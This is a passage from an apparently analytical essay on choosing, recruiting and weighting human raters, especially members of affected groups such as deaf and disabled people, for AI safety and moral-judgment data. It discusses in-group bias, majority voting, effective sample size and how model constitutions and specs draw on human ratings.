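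The gaps between groups also shrank when raters predicted other people's reactions instead of describing their own. The probability that a Black rater scored an image as more harmful than a white rater did fell from 0.57 to 0.53, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it fell from 0.55 to 0.52. The groups thus differed more in how the images affected them than in how they thought the images affected others, as one would expect if in-group raters' main advantage is their first-hand reports.

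### Disabled raters in India

*Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) compared how two groups of affected people, 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, rated 100 comments from the ableism dataset for ableism. The Indian raters gave the ableist comments slightly higher scores (6.97 against 6.47), but they also gave higher scores to harmless comments (2.43 against 1.12), so they may simply have used the scale differently.

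| Comment | Ableism score, U.S. | Ableism score, India |
|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.11 | 9.56 |
| "But you're so young to be on all this medication!" | 7.04 | 3.30 |
| Telling someone with ADHD that they are a superhero | 6.89 | 2.40 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 5.28 | 1.63 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 0.67 | 8.13 |

Both the American and Indian raters condemned open hatred. The Americans also disliked being praised for coping, but many Indian raters thought such praise was kindly meant. The Americans thought the question about a partner was rude to anyone and had nothing to do with disability, but Indian raters wrote that it could make a disabled person fear that their partner stayed out of pity.

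The researchers describe Indian raters who welcomed encouragement as "overlooking the infantilizing or dismissive tone", which treats the American reading as correct. Adaptive preference could support that reading, because people used to worse treatment may be grateful for a patronizing compliment. But these raters objected strongly to pity and to the question about a partner, so they were still willing to complain. One of them wrote, "sometimes I do want to be commended for being 'positive.'" An outsider who agreed with the Americans would have no good reason to tell her she was wrong about her own reaction.

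The study also translated the comments into formal and casual Hindi. Indian raters found it toxic to ask a blind person why they don't get better glasses when the question was in formal Hindi, but in casual Hindi they took it for a friend's question. Several language models tended to rate the casual version as more harmful. The human raters used knowledge of Hindi that the models lacked, but any Hindi speaker, disabled or not, could have supplied it.

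A developer who wanted to replace in-group raters with a language model would also need to test it on each group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) did this with safety ratings from raters who fell into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models matched the whole pool of raters well enough to pass, but only Gemma-3-12B also passed in every group. The other three failed for Latinx raters. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group is not a reliable fix, since *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that this often fails for the groups it is meant to represent.

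### Why a gap does not show who is right

All these studies measure how offensive or harmful people think something is. When two groups give different scores, the scores alone cannot show which group judged better. In-group raters may notice something real that others miss, or they may be more willing to defend their own side.

Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, separated these explanations by changing only the target of a comment. In their first experiment, 316 American Democrats and Republicans read 48 comments, half abusive and half mildly critical, and flagged any they would normally report. Some participants saw "Hang all Republican supporters", and others saw the same sentence about Democrats. Four more experiments covered people on each side of disputes about vaccination, climate change and abortion. Across the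 five experiments, participants were 17 to 63 percent more likely to flag abuse of their own side than abuse of the other side.

The threats were worded the same for both parties, so neither side could have understood them better. A Democrat may sincerely be more upset by a threat to Democrats, but if she is also more willing to overlook the same threat to Republicans, her flags are a biased guide to which comments a website should remove. Such group loyalty could explain some of the one-point gap on ableist comments, but it cannot explain why in-group raters in ModelCitizens were often more lenient than outsiders. Party members also choose their side and compete with the other, so loyalty may be stronger among them than among deaf people, for example.

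*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) asked people to label the emotions in posts written in African American English. In-group raters agreed with one another slightly more than out-group raters did and identified more of every emotion except disgust. This fits the idea that in-group raters noticed emotions that others missed, since people who know a dialect should read it more accurately. But agreement alone doesn't show that a group shares knowledge rather than a bias, because partisans also agree with one another.

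*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that disagreement between groups is often informative, and that feedback from affected communities brings safety tests closer to the harm people actually experience. In one of its examples, men rated a set of AI answers as less toxic than women did. In the same data, conservative and Black raters found the answers more emotionally aware than liberal and white raters did. It is hard to say which of these groups would be harmed most by an answer that lacks emotional awareness, so the advice to listen to affected people does not determine whose ratings to use.

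To find out which raters are right, a researcher needs something to check the ratings against. The definition of toxicity that Goyal and colleagues used includes a prediction that the comment is likely to make people leave. A website could count how many people in each group stop posting after reading certain comments, and see whether in-group or out-group raters predicted those departures better. That would be a fair test of the raters' knowledge, but it wouldn't determine how many departures justify deleting a comment.

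### Screening for experience and prompting people to recall it

Developers usually recruit in-group raters by asking about identity on a form. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested whether this brings relevant experience into the ratings. Their 104 participants each judged ten short posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. The researchers wrote the posts to sound like ordinary opinions and chose ones that someone from the group concerned would plausibly read differently.

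Half of the participants had passed a screen for relevant experience. They had migrated if the topic was immigration, belonged to a minority faith if it was religion, and were women or LGBTQ if it was gender and sexuality. Separately, 60 of the 104 participants did an exercise before rating anything. They read a short scene, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants, and a chatbot asked them about their own connection to the subject. A program turned their answers into a short first-person account, which they could reread while rating.

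| Comparison | How relevant the posts felt (1–5) | How harmful the posts seemed (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Screened for experience, or not | 3.38 and 2.97 (p = .026) | No significant difference (p = .61) |
| Prompted to recall experience, or not | 3.35 and 2.94 (p = .041) | 3.12 and 2.78 (p = .029) |

The screened participants thought the posts had more to do with them than the other participants did, but the two groups gave similar harm ratings. Prompting raised harm ratings in both groups, by 0.28 points among the screened participants and 0.40 among the rest. The share of posts rated "clearly harmful" rose from 9.5 to 17.3 percent.

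The screening result does not prove that experience makes no difference. With 52 people in each group, a study has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of just over half a standard deviation, but will often miss smaller ones. The screens were also crude, since seven people in the group without relevant experience later said they had some. Even so, the researchers had chosen posts on which background should matter most, so the lack of a clear gap is more surprising.

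Munir and colleagues conclude that experience affects a rating only if it is active in the person's mind. They analysed the written explanations of 24 participants. Among those who had not passed a screen, 10 percent of explanations drew on the writer's own background without prompting, and 48 percent did with prompting. Participants often wrote about a different part of their background from the one the form had asked about. For example, some straight men who judged posts about gender and sexuality wrote about their social class or the region where they grew up.

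This shows that a form misses much of what people bring to a judgment, but not that what they recalled was useful. A man's memories of growing up poor may help him recognize contempt, or they may have little to do with whether a post harms gay people. The exercise could also have made participants feel that the researchers expected them to find harm. The researchers reply that raters agreed less after the exercise, whereas pressure towards one answer should have made them agree more. On posts about gender, the average hardly changed because some participants became stricter and others more lenient. On posts about religion, however, participants mostly gave harsher ratings, as they would under such pressure.

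The prompting effect also resembles one in the interviews of the 1930s, in which former slaves' answers varied with the interviewer. Munir and colleagues warn that someone could use a similar exercise to produce whatever ratings they wanted. A developer who adopts the exercise should therefore also report the unprompted raters' answers.

Recruiting by identity alone is thus a weak way to obtain the testimony of affected people, because it makes relevant experience more likely but does not establish that a rater has it or will use it. Identity also predicts individual answers poorly. If a Black rater has a 0.57 probability of finding an image more harmful than a white rater does, counting ties as half, the white rater is stricter in about four pairs out of ten. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, warns against assuming that individuals rate as their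 group does on average. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* found some disagreement among raters in 85.3 percent of cases, and much of it must be within groups.

Some researchers do not try to find a group's view. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) holds that there is "no singular belief system or shared opinion that a community holds". It studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way, and recruited Black and LGBTQ people and women through organizations for AI researchers. These raters were well placed to explain how their own circles use the words, but they were more educated than most people who hear them. A developer could use their explanations to decide what to ask a broader sample.

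### Moral and policy questions

Few experiments compare the moral verdicts of affected and unaffected people on the same question. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a 2026 study, collected about 23,000 answers on everyday scenarios, with ten people choosing the better of two actions in each. Different demographic groups favoured the actions at similar rates. However, the scenarios were not about those groups, so nobody was judging a practice that mainly affected people like themselves.

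*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) examines how other people's disagreement and certainty influence readers' verdicts on 135 real dilemmas posted online. Almost half of the dilemmas affect someone vulnerable, most often a child. The study did not recruit raters who had been in the child's position, though adults with such experience, such as those once rejected by their families, could have judged the same posts.

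*What do suicide loss survivors think of physician-assisted suicide* surveyed 529 people in Germany, some of whom had lost someone to suicide. The bereaved and the general population gave broadly similar answers. Both groups mostly approved of physician-assisted suicide for people with terminal illnesses and were divided about it for people with mental disorders. Bereaved relatives are close observers of suicide, but an assisted-suicide law would apply to them only if they became patients themselves.

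Patients can also want something different from what others assume they want. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes an Australian survey in which the public mostly wanted organs to go to the sickest patients or those who had waited longest, while health professionals preferred recipients likely to live longest. In a German interview study, patients and their representatives also favoured people with a higher life expectancy. The two studies used different methods in different countries, so they do not establish that patients generally agree with health professionals. They do show that sympathy for patients is not a reliable guide to what patients want. The German patients also had a personal stake, since a rule that favours long life expectancy helps some patients at the expense of others.

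Former patients may also be unrepresentative because they all survived their treatment. *Citizen attitudes to non-treatment decision making* cites a European study in which people who had been in intensive care were far more likely than doctors and nurses to want active treatment if they became terminally ill. The former patients knew what the treatment felt like, but the doctors and nurses had seen it fail as well as succeed.

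The largest body of comparisons concerns how good or bad it is to live with an illness. Health economists score a state of health from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health) and multiply the score by the number of years a person spends in that state. *A Systematic Literature Review of Health Utility Values in Breast Cancer* found that patients gave higher scores than the public did. For acute low back pain, a study cited in *Quality-of-life survey of pancreatic cancer patients* found a gap of 0.098. The pattern may not be general, since *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* notes that two meta-analyses reached conflicting results.

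A gap of this size could change which treatments a health service pays for. Suppose the public scores an illness at 0.6 and patients score it at 0.7. A drug that cures the illness for ten years is worth 4 healthy years by the public's score and 3 by the patients'. A drug that gives someone ten more years with the illness is worth 6 by the public's score and 7 by the patients'. Relying on patients' scores would therefore raise the value of treatments that keep people with the illness alive and lower the value of cures, so patients who truthfully say that their lives are going well may make it harder for others to get a cure.

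Researchers do not agree on why the scores differ. Patients may have adapted to their condition, or healthy people may imagine it inaccurately. *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* (Powell, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) reports on focus groups in which 30 members of the British public discussed the discrepancy, and describes its causes as poorly understood. In the pancreatic cancer survey, physicians, who did not have the disease but knew people who did, also tended to give higher scores than the public. Personal adaptation cannot explain their answers, so at least some of the gap probably comes from what people learn by seeing an illness up close.

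## Choosing and weighting raters for moral questions

A developer can recruit affected people because they know things others do not, or because the model's behaviour will affect them and they deserve a say in it. These reasons lead to different pools of raters and different ways of handling disagreement.

### Three roles for a rater

In the simplest role, which Coyne calls extension, the rater judges cases that the developers have no time for and tries to answer as they would. If the developers think the rater got a case wrong, they can overrule the answer. A rater who supplies evidence tells the developers something they did not know, either a fact or what a community thinks. A rater with authority helps decide what the model should do, and the developers have a reason to comply even if they think the decision is mistaken.

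| Role | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Someone has misread the developers |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, is this harmful? | Someone is mistaken |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good observers of the community | Would most people find this offensive? | The community is divided |
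| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the model be able to say this? | The public is divided and needs a fair way to settle it |

Suppose a user asks a model whether a school for deaf children should forbid signing in class, and a developer wants raters to compare possible answers. If the raters' job is to extend the developer's own judgment to more cases, deaf adults have no special claim to be chosen. If their job is to provide evidence, deaf adults can say what it is like to follow a lesson by lip-reading. A hearing teacher who has spent years in such classrooms may know as much about how the pupils get on, so the developer should recruit her too, and could drop a deaf rater who turned out to know little. But if the developer recruits deaf people because such rules apply to people like them, the teacher has no equal claim, and being badly informed is not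 a reason to drop a deaf rater.

Coyne instead thinks a group of raters can have authority if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to follow their decisions. Deaf people would then get places only in proportion to their share of the public, so a pool of twelve might include none, although Coyne mentions the view that small groups should have some influence beyond their numbers. Reserving half the places for deaf people needs a further argument, such as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle that power should be proportional to people's stakes in the decision.

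Developers who mix the roles can defeat their own purpose. They might recruit people with varied experiences of harm and then average out their differences, or ask for a community's standards and exclude everyone who disagrees with the company. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could not tell whose idea of harmless to apply. He also warns that a company may claim to have handed a decision to experts or the public while keeping control of it, so that it seems less responsible for the result than it is.

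Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each kind of question. In the deaf school case, a developer could ask people with relevant experience how the rule affects pupils and ask a representative group whether the model should take a side.

### Finding out whom a question affects

An insult usually names its target, so a program can often identify who is targeted. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a small language model to list the groups that a comment might harm. They also labelled 100 comments by hand. The model's list matched theirs exactly for 58 percent of the comments and at least partly for 81 percent.

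Moral questions are harder because their wording may not mention the people they affect. For example, a question about whether schools should "prioritize spoken language" does not mention deaf children. Someone therefore has to work out who would be subject to the practice before recruiting raters. In this case, it would be deaf pupils, including those who would never learn to speak well. Adults who once attended such schools are the nearest available witnesses. Parents and teachers are worth asking too, but the developer should record their answers separately, as evidence from observers.

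OpenAI's research on public input shows how easily a general survey can miss the people most affected. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how a model should answer various prompts. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants had to be able to read English, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), and Senegal's official language is French, so few women in polygynous marriages there could have taken part. Participants did think of these women, and one proposed that the answer mention "potential drawbacks for women", but this was an outsider's guess about what such women would want a reader to know.

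### Recruiting

A pool for the question about the school should include deaf adults who learned by speech, by signs and by both. Adolphe Bélanger complained in 1889 that the deaf congress had heard only from people taught through signs, and a pool drawn from a single deaf association might have the same fault. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of four collections of harmful language, similarly recommends that many women "of different backgrounds" rate slurs against women. It also suggests using fewer raters on items that hardly anyone disputes, which would free money for the contested ones.

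Relevant experience does not always match demographic categories. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of Twitter posts by young people involved in gangs in Chicago. Residents with ties to the community read the posts very differently from graduate students of social work, even though the students had trained for the task. Asking raters only about their age and race would not have identified the residents as the better readers.

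Díaz and colleagues also describe an imaginary project on abusive tweets that recruits people who have experienced online harassment. The researchers pick some tweets they all agree are toxic and exclude anyone who does not label them toxic. This is a reasonable way to remove careless raters if the tweets are clear enough. On a disputed moral question, the same check would settle the answer in advance. If the organizers at Milan had admitted only people who agreed that speech was superior to signs, they would have learned nothing from the vote.

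### Asking

Raters often have reason to give the answer they think the developer wants. In a survey that Díaz and colleagues cite, 94 percent of crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) had had work rejected or gone unpaid. Workers also tend to assume that whoever set the task knows best, and they resolve unclear cases by guessing what that person would say. Susan Hamlin faced a similar problem, with much more at risk, when she spoke to a woman she thought came from the welfare office. A developer can reduce the problem by promising to pay raters for every careful answer, whatever their view, and by having someone else collect some of the answers as a check. Deaf raters should also be able to answer in sign language.

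Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, tested a way of finding out where a judgment comes from, which they call reflexive annotating. Thirty crowd workers went through three stages:

1. They stated their ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. They wrote down how each of these had helped or hindered them in life.
3. They rated the fairness of two texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for luxury skin care. They then marked the passages that had influenced them, linked each passage to a part of their own background, and explained the link briefly.

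Some people changed their minds as they wrote. A Black woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly. Others became aware of what they did not know. One white man wrote that he sometimes found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities.

The explanations also show when a rating is not a moral verdict. The skin care advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One woman wrote that this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she was not pretty enough. Both women were reporting how the words made them feel. From the ratings alone, a developer could not tell if they were judging whether the advertisement was fair or just reacting to it.

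The study had no comparison group, so it does not establish that reflection improved people's judgments. Munir and colleagues' similar exercise raised harm ratings, and a developer would need to know whether it helped raters recognize harm or merely prompted them to give higher ratings. The method is also slow. Participants took an average of 32 minutes to judge two texts and were paid £9 an hour. At that rate, having twelve raters judge each of 1,000 texts would cost about £29,000 in pay. A large company could afford this for its hardest moral questions, though probably not for every comparison it needs.

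### What majority vote discards

When raters disagree, the usual method is to keep the majority's answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what this loses in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the training set, they disagreed on 48.7 percent of the posts. If two called a post hate speech and the third called it offensive, majority vote recorded it as hate speech and dropped the third answer.

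On 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, raters disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. The raters had also highlighted the words that influenced them. On these 405 posts, most pairs of raters who chose different labels had highlighted many of the same words, which suggests that they read the post similarly but had different standards for calling it hateful rather than offensive.

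Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three models. One learned from the majority labels. Another learned from the proportions, so that a two-to-one split counted as 67 and 33 percent. The third learned to imitate 106 individual workers and averaged its predictions for them.

| Trained on | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong about hate or offence |
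|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Individual workers | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers should fix the problem when they collect ratings, because changing the training method afterwards does not help. The accuracy figures are weaker support for this than they appear, because they compare each prediction with a single label. A model that had learned the outvoted worker's view perfectly would have scored badly. The confidence figures are more useful. A developer could have a person review posts when the model's confidence is low, but for the model trained on majority labels, confidence was often high even when the prediction was wrong.

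HateXplain does not record who the workers were, so the study cannot show how often the outvoted worker belonged to the group under attack. "Minority" in the study's title refers to the outvoted workers. To protect affected people in particular, a developer needs to know which raters are affected.

### Predicting the ratings of missing people

A pool of raters often contains few or no members of the group that a text is about. Fleisig and colleagues tried to predict the missing ratings. Their data came from an earlier project in which five Americans rated each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). They trained a model to predict each person's rating from the comment, a description of the person, and their answers to a short survey about life online. For a new comment, another program identifies the target group, and the model predicts how members of that group would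 rate it.

Predictions of the target group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. The method also predicted disagreement within the group, which an average can hide, with 28 percent less error.

A model given only the text was off by 0.88 points when predicting individual ratings. Adding the rater's full demographic details reduced the error to 0.79, and so did adding the survey answers instead. Race alone did not help, but race combined with the rater's social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem also reduced the error to 0.79. Developers can therefore avoid asking intrusive questions about sexuality or religion. But asking raters whether toxic posts are a problem is close to asking them for the rating itself, so their answers help predict the rating without showing that they have any special knowledge.

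*Beyond Consensus* finds that the most successful models learn what raters have in common while letting individuals or groups differ, which helps when each person has rated only a few items. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several such models and notes that an earlier version of the language model Llama did not benefit from demographic details, even after special training.

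Other researchers tell a language model to answer as a member of a group, with mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) notes that a person's earlier ratings predict their judgments better than demographic labels do. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked models to describe themselves as members of different groups. The models' self-descriptions as Hispanic and Middle Eastern people contained more stereotyped words and varied less than those for other groups.

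A predicted rating is an outsider's estimate of what affected people would say. Hammond made such an estimate when he claimed to know what three million slaves thought. A model's estimate is better than his because researchers can test it against real ratings, but it cannot include an objection that nobody in the data made. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using their model to find comments on which the target group probably disagrees with the majority and then asking more people from that group.

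### The cost of weighting a few people heavily

Suppose the pool for the question about the school has twelve raters, of whom two are deaf, and the developer wants the deaf raters to have half the influence. Each of them then gets a weight of 0.25, and each of the other ten gets 0.05. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for how many equally weighted raters would give an equally precise average. It divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares:

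effective number = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights add up to 1, and their squares add up to 2 × 0.0625 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.15, so the effective number of raters is 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7. The developer has paid twelve people but gets the precision of fewer than seven equally weighted raters. The two deaf raters account for 0.125 of the 0.15, so most of the uncertainty now comes from which two deaf people happened to join.

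| Pool | Deaf raters' share of the weight | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 deaf, 10 others | 17% | 12 |
| 2 deaf, 10 others | 50% | 6.7 |
| 6 deaf, 6 others | 50% | 12 |
| 6 deaf, 10 others | 50% | 15 |

Replacing four of the hearing raters with deaf ones gives deaf people half the influence without any loss of precision. It also makes disagreement among deaf people easier to see. If 30 percent of deaf people hold a minority view, the chance that no randomly chosen deaf rater holds it is 49 percent with two deaf raters and 12 percent with six.

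Heavy weighting may still be better than equal weighting if the developer cannot find more deaf raters. Suppose deaf people would on average rate an answer 2 out of 5 and hearing people would rate it 4. Equal weights produce an average of about 3.7, and giving the deaf raters half the total weight produces 3.0. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point, the weighting raises the average's standard error only from 0.29 to 0.39. The change in the average is larger than the loss of precision, but the benefit depends on the two deaf raters being typical of deaf people.

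The developer should also fix the weights before seeing the answers. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) had a language model decide how much each affected party should count as it scored variants that shared the same question. The weights should have stayed the same, but they drifted, and with eight parties this moved scores by an average of 14 percent of their standard deviation. People can also change the weights on purpose, trying different ones until they like the result.

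A trained model may not reflect even well-chosen weights. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses that the model's behaviour is what ultimately matters. If 60 percent of the weighted ratings favour one answer, training can produce a model that gives that answer every time, so the other 40 percent have no effect. On questions that divide raters, a developer may do better to train the model to explain the disagreement.

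### Testing a procedure on past cases

A developer can test a procedure against the historical disputes, for example by asking whether it would have found people who were silent. Someone recruiting sterilized women in Virginia in 1930 would have needed hospital records to find Doris Buck, who thought she had had an operation for appendicitis. Recruiting through a website today misses people in prison and people without internet access. Fleisig and colleagues add that members of a persecuted group may be in danger if they identify themselves. A developer who cannot reach such people should at least report who is missing, and should not count their absence as agreement.

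The California survey is a test of whether a procedure would detect when people express satisfaction under pressure. A majority vote among its 173 patients would have produced the label "no objection". If Gosney and Popenoe had also removed patients who disagreed with them too often, as OpenAI did with prospective raters in 2022, they would have excluded the 25 who expressed regret. A better procedure would record what each person stood to lose by complaining. It would also include people who had been out of the hospital for years, and have someone with no power over the patients repeat some of the interviews.

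The Zurich survey of 1955 is a test case for whether a procedure would record divided opinion. About four-fifths of the women surveyed wanted to vote on something, but a yes-or-no label on the full vote would have recorded women as opposed. The developer should record how many people gave each answer and ask what a person wants for herself separately from what she thinks others should be allowed.

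Averages can hide a split too, since two ratings of 1 and two of 5 have the same average as four ratings of 3. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "Opposition Index" that measures how far raters hold opposing views of the same text. Models predicting the index from the text often underestimated it for the most divisive items, so a developer needs to ask real people to find out where a group is divided.

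### Objections and replies

Critics can object that recruiting by group treats identity as expertise. *PluriHarms* (2026) supports this objection, since the rater characteristics it studied explained only about 7 percent of the variation in how harmful people found the prompts. Race and sexual orientation were not significant predictors on their own. People who had seen more online abuse did give higher ratings, which suggests recruiting for experience. But the prompts covered many subjects, and a characteristic that matters little overall may matter a great deal for questions about the group that shares it. Still, a developer should treat group membership as a reason to ask someone, and then judge what she says by her reasons and any available checks.

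Another objection is that this work burdens people who have already suffered from the practice. Muhumuza and colleagues warn that reading slurs and threats against one's own community does psychological harm. Some participants in Arzberger and colleagues' study found it painful to revisit their memories, and others gave minimal answers, perhaps to avoid doing so. Díaz and colleagues use the term "predatory inclusion" for recruiting marginalized people in ways that exploit them. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental health support.

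Recruiting more affected raters exposes more people to this burden, although each of them can then rate fewer texts. Developers can ask for less new testimony by first reading what affected people have already published. Chambellan's pamphlet and the records of the 1889 congress contain many of the arguments that a new panel of deaf raters would have to repeat.

People also disagree about who belongs to an affected group. A man who lost his hearing at sixty is deaf, but no school ever stopped him from signing. A hearing mother may have watched her deaf son struggle in class for ten years. Defining the group by the practice helps, because the group is then everyone who attended a school that banned signing or would have to attend one. If the boundary is still unclear, the developer can calculate the result under several definitions. If the result changes, as it did when slaveholders counted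 as affected by abolition, anyone using it should know that it depends on a disputed definition.

### When models do the rating

Models that follow written principles now do much of this work. In an early version of Anthropic's method, a model chose the less harmful of two answers according to a list of principles, and Anthropic reported that the trained model had received no human data on harmlessness. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution, which describes the values it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic says Claude uses it to write training material and rank possible responses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar document as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

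Human raters still matter. In its July 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes reward models trained on millions of human preference judgments, and warns that these models also learn unintended biases from the data. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a model's moral behaviour comes from such ratings and how much from written principles.

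Earlier raters also influence the models that now do the rating. OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to its Model Spec, and participants in its 2025 survey agreed with the rankings about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that it had already trained the model on human preference data, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. If those earlier raters missed something that deaf people would have noticed, a model applying a principle such as "avoid harm" may miss it too.

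Affected people can have more influence by helping to write a model's principles than by rating its answers. A deaf rater who marks one answer as bad affects that comparison, and perhaps similar ones. If she persuades the developer to add a rule that answers about deaf schools should say what happens to pupils who cannot follow speech, the rule applies to every such answer. Coyne notes that developers who write the principles alone use the model to extend their own judgment, whereas some projects let a representative group of the public choose the principles. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, propose a method for drawing up principles that represent users' expectations.

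Combining many people's principles raises the same problems as combining their ratings. CoVal's participants rated suggested criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Hitzig and colleagues published the full set, which includes conflicting criteria, and a core set of the compatible criteria with the highest average ratings, up to four per prompt. They warn that the core set often reflects the dominant views among participants. For the prompt about polygyny, the full set required the model to point out "patriarchal power dynamics" and drawbacks for women, while the core set required only that it mention how polygyny affects gender equality.

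The scoring rule for the full set also gives more weight to criteria that more people have rated. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by sixteen people counts twice as much as one that a single person rated equally highly. Participants did not see each other's added criteria, so each of those had only one rating. A point that only one affected person thought of would therefore count for less, however important it was. Asking other members of the affected group to rate the added criteria would show whether the point was widely shared.

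OpenAI kept the final decision about its Model Spec. It adopted some changes based on the survey, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. To give affected people authority, a company would have to agree in advance to accept some of their decisions. It would also need to let them check how the model applies the principles, for example by having deaf raters review a sample of the model's rankings of answers about deaf schools.
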